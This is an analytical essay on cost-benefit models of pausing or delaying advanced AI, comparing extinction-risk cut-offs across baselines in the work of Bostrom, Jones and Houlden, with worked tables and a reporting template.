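In one scenario, Phase 1 lasts five years and the risk falls by 5 percent a year. In Phase 2, researchers can examine the actual system and use it to help with safety work. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first three or four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. At these rates, the five years of Phase 1 cut the risk by 23 percent, while the first 1.3 years of Phase 2 cut it by 48 percent. Bostrom finds that if people can choose the length of both phases, and today's risk is 20 or 50 percent, they do best to skip Phase 1 if they can and then pause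 for 1.3 years.

Two paths with the same launch date can have very different risks, depending on whether developers spend the extra time before or after they have the dangerous system. The size of the difference comes from Bostrom's assumptions, since nobody has observed either phase. His model also leaves out the risk that the finished system escapes or someone steals it while developers are working with it.

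The death rate may also change during Phase 2. The table gives the best pause length in the same scenario, with a 3 percent discount rate except where stated.

| Death rate during the pause | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 1 in 40 | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Falls to 1 in 1,400 | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.4 years |
| Falls to 1 in 1,400, discount rate 1.5% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 22.2 years |
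| Doubles to 1 in 20 | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

If people stop dying of old age before the launch, they can wait longer for a safer one. The treatments would not even need to exist yet. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year wait would then lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would now.

This matters for any path on which today's models keep spreading, since those models might help researchers find such treatments. Bostrom thinks a quick fall in mortality is unlikely, because new medicines must go through trials and then reach people worldwide. He considers a sudden rise more likely, for example if nearly capable AI helps someone make a biological weapon. An analyst who expects medical gains from the spread of today's models should include them in W, along with any extra deaths from misuse of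 those models.

People might also learn during the pause whether the system is safe. Bostrom adds imperfect safety tests, which developers repeat each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average launch risk from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, good results let people launch two years sooner on average, at a slightly higher risk. Testing makes people better off in both scenarios. A delayed path with testing has a range of possible launch dates, each with its own probability, so the analyst should average welfare over those dates instead of calculating it at the average date.

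### Six-month pauses and best pauses

Houlden's extension of Jones's model tests a shorter delay. The planner can run advanced AI for a chosen number of years and then switch it off. While the AI runs, the economy grows by 30 percent a year and the annual risk of extinction is 1 percent. When it is off, growth is 2 percent. A six-month pause before switching AI on lowers the annual risk to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent.

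In most of the cases Houlden tries, the pause reduces welfare because people discount later growth. It raises welfare only if utility curvature (γ) is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. The best result is a 3.27 percent gain in the discounted value of the future, and Houlden describes losses of around 0.4 percent. A six-month pause with plausible effects can therefore be good or bad, depending on γ and the discount rate.

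Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the annual risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. The original results suggested that a pause was worthwhile only in a few cases, with best lengths such as 5 and 13 years. In August 2025, Houlden announced an error in the code, which had stopped at the best answer near its starting point and missed better ones further away. With the corrected code, some pause is best in more cases. The original table, which Houlden left in place, is therefore unreliable, as is any claim based on it that the best pause is usually zero.

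Jones's simpler model, in which people face the whole risk at once, also produces long waits. If γ is 2 and a 5 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, a planner who expects only income gains should wait about 14 years, when the risk will have fallen to 1.1 percent. Waiting that long is better than launching now or never launching. If AI would also halve the death rate, the same planner should launch immediately. Leaving out mortality can therefore move the best launch date from today to about 2040.

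### Objections to waiting

Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, and a small chance of this can be enough to reject a pause. Suppose five years of waiting would cut the risk from 5 to 1 percent, γ is 2 and AI would halve mortality. Launching after the pause is then worth 439.8, launching now 435.1 and never launching only 325, so a 4 percent chance that the pause never ends removes its advantage. If AI would leave mortality unchanged, the objection has almost no force, because never launching is about as good as launching at a 5 percent risk.

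How likely a pause is to end depends on who pauses. If a leading company pauses alone, the pause ends when a rival catches up. Bostrom considers an international prohibition the most likely to become permanent, since developers would have nowhere else to go. He suggests that the United States and China could instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres are idle. OpenAI resumed training after both of its pauses in 2026, but it was under competitive pressure, so this is weak evidence of how a treaty would end.

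Another objection is that waiting may not make AI much safer. In Bostrom's undiscounted model with no safety progress, people should launch at once even at a 95 percent risk. He responds by proposing a late pause, when researchers have the real system to work on. He adds that an early pause could backfire if people conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again. His case for a late pause relies on a burst of safety progress that he assumes and can't yet demonstrate. As a more modest check, someone who expects AI to halve mortality and puts today's risk at 5 percent can use the break-even table to ask whether five more years of research would plausibly lower that risk to 2.1 percent.

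Some of Bostrom's readers have objected that his rule would never lead to a launch. If it gives a wait of three years now, people who apply it again next year to everyone then alive might get another three years, and so on. In the simplest model, this repeated delay happens only if the risk doesn't fall. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the rule gives a wait of 9.4 years. Three years later, the risk is 36 percent and the rule gives a wait of 6.4 more years, so the launch date hasn't changed.

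People may not follow the rule. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. The people in charge may also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, because others replace them before they grow old. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he is less confident if a single developer or an international body controls the date. An analyst can allow for endless postponement by giving a permanent pause its own probability.

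Häggström makes the most fundamental criticism in *Full speed ahead!*, which is that Bostrom considers only people alive today and reduces their interests mostly to the length and quality of their own lives. Many people care about what happens after they die, and few would accept a large chance of human extinction in return for a thousand-year life. Häggström also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

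Bostrom says in the paper that he leaves future generations for later work. He has replied to similar complaints that he doesn't endorse this view all things considered, and that it is useful to work out one part of a complicated ethics at a time. Häggström doesn't accept the disclaimer as a defence, because Bostrom chose which part to publish first and policymakers may act on it.

Relaxing the restriction even modestly, out of concern for later generations, changes the answer a great deal. Suppose, in a calculation similar to one a reader of the paper proposed, that people alive today would give up a tenth of their remaining life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the launch risk would be 6 percent instead of 19. Consent is harder to fit into the model, because it restricts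 who may decide and doesn't change how good any outcome is.

### When it is no longer the same frontier

Everything so far assumes that a delay changes the date and the risk but does not change the frontier. This becomes less plausible as the delay gets longer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a world in which AI fully automates AI research only in 2045. China and the United States are about equally likely to be in the lead, and AI has long been part of the economy and society. People who work on AI safety have had 20 more years to understand the problem and gather resources, although they may lack good ways to spend the money. Simply moving a 2027 launch to 2045 would leave out these differences.

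Even a short pause can change who builds the frontier. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen:

- Developers move to less cooperative states, or the most scrupulous ones stop while others carry on.
- Governments exempt national security work, so that armed forces take over from companies. They may put more emphasis on destructive uses and allow less outside oversight.
- Countries sign an agreement, and some of them cheat in secret.
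- The pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary computers, and nobody can control them any longer.

A frontier built in any of these ways may match today's companies on capability tests but carry a different risk. Its benefits may also differ, for example if a military keeps the best systems to itself. In the formula, both δ_d and A change, so the analyst should give each possible developer a separate branch with its own probability.

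Suppose that after a five-year pause there is a four in five chance that careful developers launch AI first, with a 2 percent risk, and a one in five chance that careless ones do, with a 15 percent risk. The average risk is 4.6 percent. With γ at 2 and mortality unchanged, a planner who faces a 5 percent risk today breaks even at 4.5 percent, so this pause is slightly worse than launching now, even though it would cut the careful developers' risk by more than half. If an inspection agreement reduced the chance of careless developers launching first to one in ten, the average risk would be 3.3 percent and the pause would be clearly better.

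## Checking that the comparison path moves forward in time

Life without fast AI keeps changing on every path described so far. An analyst can build such a path and still, when stating the result, wrongly compare a future with AI to today's income, health and technology held constant.

At 2 percent annual growth, people will be about 49 percent richer in 20 years without AI. Suppose a forecaster expects incomes to double by 2046 with fast AI. Nearly half of that rise would happen anyway, so AI would make people only 35 percent richer than they would otherwise be. With γ at 2, ordinary growth accounts for about two-thirds of the welfare gain from doubling incomes, and AI accounts for only about one-third.

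### A baseline is a projection

Official guidance on cost-benefit analysis rules this error out. EPA (2017), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for its analysts, defines a baseline as the "best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation or policy action". Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions to agencies on analysing regulations, has the same rule, and under its 2003 version, agencies should consider how markets would evolve. The office replaced that version in 2023 but reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so anyone citing the circular should check which version they have.

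Agencies often don't project their baselines forward in time. Researchers at George Mason University's Mercatus Center graded 72 US regulations from 2008 to 2010 on whether the agency had described the world without the regulation "not just now but in the future". The average score was 2.4 out of 5. Four regulations scored zero because the baseline was unclear or missing, and 15 scored one because the agency asserted a baseline without evidence.

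The UK government's Green Book tells analysts to ask how people and organisations would pursue their own aims without the new policy, and how public bodies would use their existing budgets. If governments halted the training of new models, for example, AI companies would probably move engineers to products, and hospitals would keep buying the tools already on sale. The Green Book also recommends that analysts usually present each option's costs and benefits in absolute terms, not as differences from business as usual. For AI, that would mean publishing income, adoption and death rates for both paths, year by year, so that readers could see if the slower path showed no change over time.

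### A model in which nothing grows without AI

The static model at the start of Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* uses the static present as its comparison path. The planner chooses T, the number of years to run advanced AI. While it runs, consumption grows at the rate g and people face an extinction risk of δ a year. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk take effect at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and if it does, people consume e^(gT) times today's amount forever. If the planner never runs the AI, they consume today's amount forever.

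Another year of AI is worth its risk as long as

v(c) < g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, which is 6 today and rises as people grow richer. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk each year, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until v reaches 10. With γ at 2, v equals 7c − 1, and the planner stops when consumption is 1.57 times today's. The last column of the table is not in Jones's paper and gives the time that ordinary 2 percent growth would take to reach the same consumption.

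| Utility curvature (γ) | Best time to run AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk | Time needed without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% | About 200 years |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 23 years |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 12 years |

If the risk is 2 percent a year, g/δ is only 5, which is already below 6, and the planner never starts.

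With γ at 2, the planner accepts a 4 percent chance of human extinction to get an income that people would have had in 23 years anyway. By then, ordinary growth would have raised v to 10, and under the same rule the planner would leave the AI off. Jones built the model to show the forces at work, and his fuller model includes 2 percent growth without AI. His paper also mentions, to give a sense of scale, that US output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

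The static assumption also affects what the model implies for poor people. Jones points out that they would be more willing to gamble, because extra income is worth more to them. But people in a poor country that grows at 6 percent a year will be more than three times as rich in 20 years, so they have much less reason to gamble than people who would otherwise stay poor.

### Houlden's correction

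Houlden lets growth and risk unfold year by year and adds 2 percent growth whenever the AI is off. Solving that version of the model gives a new condition for running the AI another year:

V(c) < (g − g₀) / δ

V(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) × [1 + (γ − 1) × g₀ / ρ] − 1 / (γ − 1)

Here g₀ is growth without AI and ρ is the discount rate. V(c) measures how much people would lose from extinction, including the value of future growth. If g₀ is zero, the condition is the same as Jones's.

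The table compares the two versions at a risk of 1 percent a year.

| Growth with AI | Utility curvature (γ) | Best running time, no growth without AI | Best running time, 2% growth without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.01 | 37 years | 15 years |
| 10% | 2 | 4.5 years | Never used |
| 10% | 3 | 2.4 years | Never used |
| 30% | 1.01 | 68 years | 62 years |
| 30% | 2 | 5.0 years | 3.6 years |
| 30% | 3 | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |

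Houlden reports the fall from 37 to 15 years and finds that the planner gives up AI altogether when utility is more curved. The starting point is 37 years rather than Jones's 40 because Houlden sets γ at 1.01 instead of 1. The figures for 30 percent growth come from the condition above with a 5 percent discount rate, which also reproduces Houlden's 15 years.

Growth without AI shortens the best running time in two ways. First, it reduces what AI adds from 10 points of growth to 8. With γ at 1.01, this alone cuts the best running time from 37 to 19 years. Second, it makes extinction worse, because people would lose a future that was going to improve. This cuts the best running time further, from 19 to 15 years.

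With γ at 2, subtracting the 2 points would still leave a running time of 2.5 years. But V at today's consumption is 8.8, compared with 6 in the static model, so AI has to add more than 8.8 points of growth for each point of risk. It adds only 8, so the planner never switches it on.

The correction is small when AI growth is 30 percent, because 28 points of extra growth are nearly as good as 30. Houlden adds that people grow so rich while the AI is running that another 2 percent a year afterwards is worth little to them. If the risk is 2 percent a year and AI growth is 10 percent, the correction doesn't change the decision, since even in the static model it is better not to use AI.

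So assuming a static present distorts the result most when the decision is close. It also hides the importance of the discount rate, which cancels out of Jones's static model. If the economy grows without AI, a planner who cares more about the future has more to protect. At a 2 percent discount rate, the best running time with γ at 1.01 falls from 37 years to about 9.

### Four tests

An analyst can check a pair of paths by asking these questions:

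1. Do both paths have dates?
2. Does income grow on both?
3. Does adoption of AI change on both?
4. Do hazards, such as disease, war and engineered viruses, change on both?

Comparing the two paths at different dates mixes ordinary growth with the effect of faster AI. An analyst who compares income in 2050 under fast AI with income in 2035 on the slower path credits AI with 15 years of ordinary growth, which at 2 percent a year is 35 percent. Giving the slower path the later date makes caution look too good. Phrases such as "over the next decade" often lead to mismatched dates, because a decade that begins in 2023 ends two years before one that begins in 2025.

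Leaving growth out of the slower path exaggerates the gain from AI, as in Jones's static model. The opposite mistake happens when an analyst takes a study's estimate of the extra growth from AI and uses it as the whole growth rate. If AI adds 1.5 points a year and the fast-AI path grows at only 1.5 percent, people on it end up poorer than people on a slower path that grows at 2 percent. (How much of that 2 percent already depends on AI is the separate problem of double counting.)

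If adoption stays fixed on the slower path, the estimated effect of new models includes gains that firms would have made with old ones. Suppose that over ten years existing models would raise output by 4 percent, and better models would bring the total to 10 percent. The better models then raise output by 5.8 percent relative to the slower path, not 10 percent.

Adoption can also be too fast on the faster-AI path. If the 10 percent growth in Jones's fuller model began only after 20 years, but people still faced the extinction risk at the start, the cut-off would fall from 4.9 to about 2.3 percent with γ at 2 and mortality unchanged. That is probably too low, because real adoption would bring some gains earlier, and AI might speed up its own adoption by doing the paperwork that regulators require.

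Hazards are the easiest of the four to miss. Jones's path without AI, for instance, keeps the death rate at 1 percent forever. If ordinary medical research would halve that rate in 30 years anyway, the cut-off for an AI that halves it immediately would drop from 29 percent to about 15 percent, with γ at 2.

Holding hazards constant can also make caution look better than it is, because some dangers may be growing. Jones summarises a paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that people may be living in a "time of perils", when they are advanced enough to face a high risk of extinction but not yet rich enough to spend what is needed to reduce it. If so, slower growth might keep them in danger for longer.

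Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year today. If it stays there on both paths, then with γ at 2 and mortality unchanged, the cut-off is 5.0 percent. If it doubles after 20 years on the slower path, and fast AI would have prevented this, the cut-off rises to 7.9 percent. A planner who expected AI to carry a 6 percent risk would therefore reject it based on today's background risk but accept it after accounting for the doubling. If the background risk doubles on both paths, the cut-off stays at about 5.0 percent. The analyst therefore has to argue that fast AI would reduce the danger, not just that the danger is growing.

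Assuming constant population growth on the slower path can bias the answer in the same direction. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) considers an AI that raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, while growth stays at 1 percent forever without it. This raises the highest acceptable risk from 30 percent in the original model to 52 percent. If birth rates kept falling without AI, population growth on the slower path would drop below 1 percent, and a planner who counts everyone's welfare would accept even more risk. Many people would reject that way of counting, but anyone who adopts it has to forecast population on both paths.

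### Growth rates, extra growth and levels

An analyst can build both paths correctly and still go wrong when filling them in from published estimates, because economists report AI's effect in three different forms. Total growth is the growth rate on the fast-AI path. Extra growth is how far that rate exceeds the rate on the slower path. A difference in level is how much richer people are on the fast-AI path at a given date. If g is growth with fast AI, b is growth on the slower path and n is the number of years, then

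extra growth = g − b

difference in level = [(1 + g) / (1 + b)]^n − 1

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that AI will add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. If AI raises output growth by the same amount and the slower path grows at 2 percent a year, output on the faster path grows at 3.5 percent. After ten years, it is 41 percent above today's level but only 16 percent above the slower path. An analyst who took the 41 percent as AI's contribution would be comparing the faster path with a static present.

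The article itself mixes levels with growth rates. AI Frontiers compares Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years with scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which output grows by 18 percent a year, and calls this a "25-fold difference". But 0.71 percent is a difference in level after a decade, while 18 percent is total growth in a single year. The table converts all three forecasts to the same forms, again treating productivity gains as equal gains in output and using 2 percent growth for the slower path.

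| | Acemoglu | Goldman Sachs | Korinek's fastest growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total growth per year | 2.07% | 3.5% | 18% |
| Extra growth per year | 0.07 points | 1.5 points | 16 points |
| Output after ten years, compared with the slower path | 0.7% higher | 16% higher | 329% higher |
| Output after ten years, compared with today | 23% higher | 41% higher | 423% higher |

Korinek's figure is about nine times Acemoglu's when both are expressed as total growth, more than 200 times as extra growth, and more than 450 times as a difference in level. None of these ratios is 25. The ratio depends so much on the form of the figures that readers can learn little from it about how far the two economists disagree unless they also know which form was used.

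The article's chart treats the forecasts more carefully than its text does, adding 2 percent growth wherever a forecaster reported only AI's extra contribution. But it applies every growth rate to the US economy, although one forecast is for the world and another covers 47 countries. The economies a forecast covers can matter as much as the form in which it is reported. The Goldman Sachs projection of 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year converts to a 16 percent difference in the level of output, more than twice the bank's 7 percent estimate for world output that O'Neill and colleagues used.

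A conversion also has to keep the forecast's end date, because the boost to growth may not last. If AI adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth forever, then with γ at 2 and mortality unchanged, Jones's cut-off is about 2.1 percent. If the boost lasts ten years, as Goldman Sachs projects, and both paths then grow at 2 percent, the cut-off is 0.9 percent.

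## The same model run against each comparison path

The effect of the comparison path is easiest to see when nothing else changes. In the calculations below, the planner always uses Jones's model with his parameters. Fast AI always means 10 percent growth from the first day and a one-time risk of extinction, and only the alternative varies:

- The static present, in which consumption never grows.
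- A no-AI path with 2 percent growth.
- A frozen-frontier path on which today's models add one percentage point of growth for ten years, after which growth returns to 2 percent.
- A delayed-frontier path with 2 percent growth for ten years, followed by the same AI with no remaining risk.
- The same path with a delay of only one year.

The table gives the extinction-risk cut-off against each. The first three columns of figures assume that AI leaves mortality unchanged.

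| Comparison path | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 2, AI halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static present | 45.5% | 12.2% | 7.0% | 34.5% |
| No AI | 36.4% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 29.0% |
| Frozen frontier | 35.5% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 28.6% |
| Safe AI ten years later | 6.6% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Safe AI one year later | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The no-AI row comes from Jones, except for its log figure, which is new because he uses a γ of 1.01 and gets 35 percent. The other rows are new calculations from his formula.

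A planner with γ at 2 who expects only income gains and puts the risk at 5 percent would find fast AI well worth it compared with the static present, not quite worth it compared with no AI, and three times too risky compared with safe AI in ten years. If the same planner also expected AI to halve mortality, they would launch now rather than wait ten years for safe AI, but would prefer to wait if the delay were one year.

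The cut-offs in the last two rows have a different meaning from those above them. A cut-off of 1.6 percent is the highest risk at which the planner would launch now instead of waiting ten years for safe AI. At a 3 percent risk, the planner still prefers launching now (331 units of welfare) to never launching (325), but prefers waiting for safe AI (336) to both.

### The integrals for γ = 2

With γ at 2, a year of life at consumption c is worth 7 − 1/c. The effective discount rate is 2 percent, so total welfare is

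U = ∫₀^∞ e^(−0.02t) × [7 − 1/c(t)] dt = 350 − ∫₀^∞ e^(−0.02t) / c(t) dt

The last integral is the shortfall from the 350-unit ceiling. It differs between paths because c(t) does.

| Path | Shortfall | Value | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static present | ∫₀^∞ e^(−0.02t) dt | 50.00 | 300.00 |
| No AI | ∫₀^∞ e^(−0.04t) dt | 25.00 | 325.00 |
| Frozen frontier | ∫₀¹⁰ e^(−0.05t) dt + e^(−0.1) ∫₁₀^∞ e^(−0.04t) dt | 7.87 + 15.16 | 326.97 |
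| Safe AI ten years later | ∫₀¹⁰ e^(−0.04t) dt + e^(0.8) ∫₁₀^∞ e^(−0.12t) dt | 8.24 + 5.59 | 336.17 |
| Fast AI | ∫₀^∞ e^(−0.12t) dt | 8.33 | 341.67 |

The factor e^(−0.1) appears because ten years of extra growth leave people about 10 percent richer from then on. The factor e^(0.8) appears because people lose 8 percentage points of growth a year during a ten-year delay and never make it up. For the ten-year delay, the cut-off is 1 − 336.17/341.67, or 1.6 percent.

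If AI halves mortality, the effective discount rate falls to 1.5 percent on the day it arrives. Welfare under fast AI becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 457.97. On the delayed path, the first ten years are worth 55.20 at the old death rate. The years after that are worth

e^(−0.2) × [7/0.015 − e^(−0.2)/0.115] = 376.25

The total is 431.45, and the cut-off is 1 − 431.45/457.97, or 5.8 percent.

### Ordinary growth and diffusion

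With γ at 2, fast AI is worth 41.67 units more than the static present, but ordinary growth without AI would supply 25 of those units, or three-fifths of the apparent gain. That share is nearly three-quarters with γ at 3 and a fifth with log utility. Using the static present causes the largest proportional error when the true cut-off is smallest.

Diffusion makes much less difference. One extra percentage point of growth for ten years is near the top of the range of estimates for today's models, yet it lowers the cut-off only from 4.9 to 4.3 percent. If output rose by 1.3 percent over the decade, as in the frozen version of Arnon's estimate, the cut-off would be 4.8 percent. Even if the extra point lasted forever, the cut-off would still be 3.4 percent. Today's models would have to support permanent growth of about 5.2 percent a year to be worth as much as safe AI in ten years.

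Medicine could change this. Suppose fast AI would halve mortality, and today's models would cut it by a tenth, immediately and for good. The cut-off against the frozen-frontier path would then fall from 29.0 to 25.2 percent, even with no extra growth. That drop is about nine times the effect of the extra point of growth for ten years.

Diffusion would also continue during a pause. If it added one percentage point of growth throughout the ten-year delay, the cut-off against that path would be 1.3 percent instead of 1.6 percent.

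### Why "later" differs so much from "never"

A planner who never launches AI avoids its extinction risk but gives up all of its benefits. One who waits ten years until AI is safe also avoids the risk, and gives up only the gain from having those benefits ten years sooner.

That second loss is large in money terms, since people on the delayed path consume only 45 percent as much as people on the fast path in every year after AI arrives. But utility is bounded, so this permanent gap soon matters little. The table shows the value of a year of life on each path with γ at 2, where the ceiling is 7.

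| Year | Fast AI | Safe AI ten years later | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.39 | 6.10 | 6.10 |
| 20 | 6.86 | 6.70 | 6.33 |
| 50 | 6.99 | 6.99 | 6.63 |

By year 50, people on the delayed path have almost caught up in welfare, though not in income. Without AI, they would take until year 100 to reach the level they reach in year 20 with fast AI.

When mortality is unchanged, there is a simple relationship between the two cut-offs. If the delay lasts d years, g₀ is growth without AI and r is the effective discount rate, then

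cut-off against safe AI later = cut-off against no AI × [1 − e^(−(r + (γ − 1)g₀)d)]

When γ is 2, the term in square brackets is 1 − e^(−0.04d). The cut-off is therefore 0.4 percent for a two-year delay, 0.9 percent for five years, 2.7 percent for 20 years and 4.2 percent for 50 years. It reaches 4.9 percent only if the delay never ends. An analyst who models a two-year pause as a world without AI would get a cut-off about 13 times too high.

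Under the formula, a ten-year delay loses 18 percent of AI's benefit with log utility, 33 percent with γ at 2 and 45 percent with γ at 3. The share rises because, when utility is more curved, more of the benefit comes in the early years, before people are near the ceiling. The cut-off still falls as γ rises because the total benefit shrinks faster than the share lost to delay grows.

If AI halves mortality, delay loses more welfare, and lost income is no longer the main part of the loss. Ten more years at the old death rate leave the population about 5 percent smaller in every later year than it would have been, which accounts for nearly four-fifths of the welfare lost. A planner who puts the risk at 5 percent would then wait at most about eight and a half years, even for perfectly safe AI. This result depends on Jones's assumption that an ordinary death and one person's share of an extinction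 count equally. He notes that many people don't see the two risks as symmetrical, which could lower the cut-offs.

The delayed path also splits the benefit of fast AI into two steps. With γ at 2 and mortality unchanged, getting safe AI in ten years instead of never is worth 11.2 units, and getting it now instead of in ten years is worth another 5.5. Someone who argues against a ten-year pause by citing all 16.7 units is counting benefits that the pause would only postpone.

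### When waiting leaves some risk

No one can promise that AI will be perfectly safe in ten years, so the planner again needs the break-even risk. With γ at 2 and mortality unchanged, the ten years of waiting are worth 55.2 units, and the period after AI arrives is worth 281.0 if nobody dies.

Suppose the risk is 2 percent today.

1. Launching now destroys 2 percent of 341.7 units on average, or 6.8 units.
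2. Waiting ten years costs 5.5 units even if AI is then perfectly safe.
3. That leaves 1.3 units for the expected loss from any risk that remains.
4. Dividing 1.3 by 281.0 gives a break-even risk of about 0.5 percent.

The delay would be worthwhile only if safety researchers eliminated three-quarters of the risk. If today's risk is 1 percent, launching now loses only 3.4 units on average, which is less than a ten-year wait loses, so a delay that long would not be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if the risk fell from 1 percent to just over 0.8 percent. If the risk fell to zero, the longest worthwhile delay would be 5.7 years.

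At a 10 percent risk, waiting is better than launching now even without any safety progress, as it was with the five-year delay. Launching now is worth 307.5 units, and launching in ten years at the same risk is worth 308.1. Never launching is worth 325, so the planner would choose that over both.

If waiting leaves the risk unchanged, launching in ten years is better than launching now only when the risk is above about 9.1 percent, even though the planner starts to prefer no AI at 4.9 percent. At 6 percent, never launching is worth 325, launching now 321.2 and launching in ten years 319.3. A planner who had to launch at that risk at some point would do better to launch now than in ten years, because the ordinary years secured by waiting are worth less than ten extra years of AI's benefits.

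Jones writes that calculations like his apply once the risk can't be lowered any further. The planner therefore has to compare AI with no AI again when the wait ends. By then, people will be 22 percent richer and have less to gain from growth, so the cut-off will have fallen from 4.9 to 4.0 percent. The next table accounts for this by comparing the delay with whichever is better today, launching now or never launching.

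| Risk today | Better option without waiting | Waiting pays if the risk in ten years is below | Required fall in risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | No risk is low enough | – |
| 2% | Launch now | 0.5% | 13% |
| 3% | Launch now | 1.7% | 6% |
| 4% | Launch now | 2.9% | 3% |
| 5% | Never launch | 4.0% | 2% |
| 10% | Never launch | 4.0% | 9% |

The required progress is smallest when the risk is near 5 percent, where launching now and never launching are about equally good. At lower risks, the planner gives up a good gamble by waiting. At higher risks, never launching is already a good alternative, so waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls a lot. If the planner must launch eventually, the break-even risks in the last two rows become 4.1 and 10.2 percent.

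Testing only a ten-year delay can also make waiting look worse than it is. Suppose the risk starts at 2 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. After ten years, it is still 0.7 percent, so a ten-year delay is no better than launching now. A three-year delay is better, though it raises welfare by less than 0.1 percent. The analyst should test several lengths before rejecting a pause, unless the proposal fixes the length.

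If risk falls on the comparison path, something on that path must cause it to fall. Houlden's extension of Jones assumes that risk falls during a pause, but Houlden concedes that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer without investment in safety. The cost of that investment would hardly affect the result. If everyone gave up 1 percent of their consumption for ten years to pay for safety research, welfare would fall by about 0.08 units, compared with a fall of 5.5 units from the delay. Whether the research would work is a much bigger uncertainty.

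### What the exercise leaves out

The delayed path assumes that everything happens exactly ten years late. If developers made up half the delay, so that all of AI's benefits arrived five years late, the cut-off against safe AI would fall from 1.6 percent to 0.9 percent. In Gan's scenario, a company's computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can keep to its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest to catch up or to do more safety research.

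Jones's AI also arrives all at once. Bostrom makes the same simplification and acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, though he expects his main points to hold for a gradual process. If income growth speeds up gradually, the cut-off is still much lower when fast AI is compared with later AI than with no AI. Suppose fast AI brings 5 percent growth for its first ten years and 10 percent after that. The cut-off falls to 4.0 percent against no AI and to 1.3 percent against safe AI ten years later, so the second is still about a third of the first. Gradual arrival could make more difference to the results for risk. If the danger came in stages, people could stop after an early warning, but the planner in the model faces the entire risk on the first day.

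The third omission is extinction risk on the slower path. Gan separates the danger of keeping a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. A pause stops only the second. His model concerns an irreversible loss of human control, which need not mean extinction. Suppose existing models carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, and this risk ends when safe AI arrives. Over a ten-year wait, this risk raises the cut-off from 1.6 to 2.5 percent. If the yearly risk continued forever on both paths, the cut-off would be only 1.7 percent. The analyst therefore has to say whether advanced AI would remove the danger from today's models.

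Of these omitted factors, catch-up would lower the cut-off and risk during the wait would raise it, so the analyst can't treat 1.6 percent as an upper or lower bound.

### How to report the result

The cut-off can vary from 0.2 to 12.2 percent with the comparison path, even if beliefs about AI stay the same, so readers can learn little from a single figure without knowing which path produced it. Whittington, in *Specifying the Baseline in Benefit Cost Analysis*, warns that analysts may choose a baseline because it gives the result they want. He argues that reporting several baselines should be standard practice because it exposes the assumptions and somewhat reduces this bias. He suggests that when people disagree about the future, each side may need to see its own baseline in the analysis.

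For AI, one path should fit the decision, and another should be one that a critic of the result would choose. The model should use the same γ, discount rate and benefits of fast AI for every path, or readers won't know what caused the difference in results.

Whittington also points out that "costs of inaction" can mean several things, depending on an unstated baseline. "The cost of slowing down" has the same problem. With γ at 2 and mortality unchanged, safe AI in ten years is 5.5 units worse than safe AI now, but 36 units better than the static present. Anyone reporting such a figure should therefore state which two paths they are comparing.

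The template below is filled in for a ten-year worldwide pause, using the assumptions from the first table.

| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who stops what, and for how long | All developers stop training more capable models for ten years |
| Path | Which future is the alternative to fast AI | Delayed-frontier path |
| Dates | When the path starts and when AI arrives, after any catch-up | Pause starts in October 2026, AI arrives in October 2036, no catch-up |
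| What continues | Growth, adoption, mortality and other hazards | 2 percent growth, 1 percent mortality, no gains from diffusion, no yearly extinction risk |
| Remaining risk | The extinction risk when AI arrives | None |
| Benefits and values | Assumptions shared by all paths | 10 percent growth with AI, mortality unchanged, γ = 2, effective discount rate of 2 percent |
| Cut-offs | The result under at least two paths | 1.6 percent against this path, 4.9 percent against no AI |
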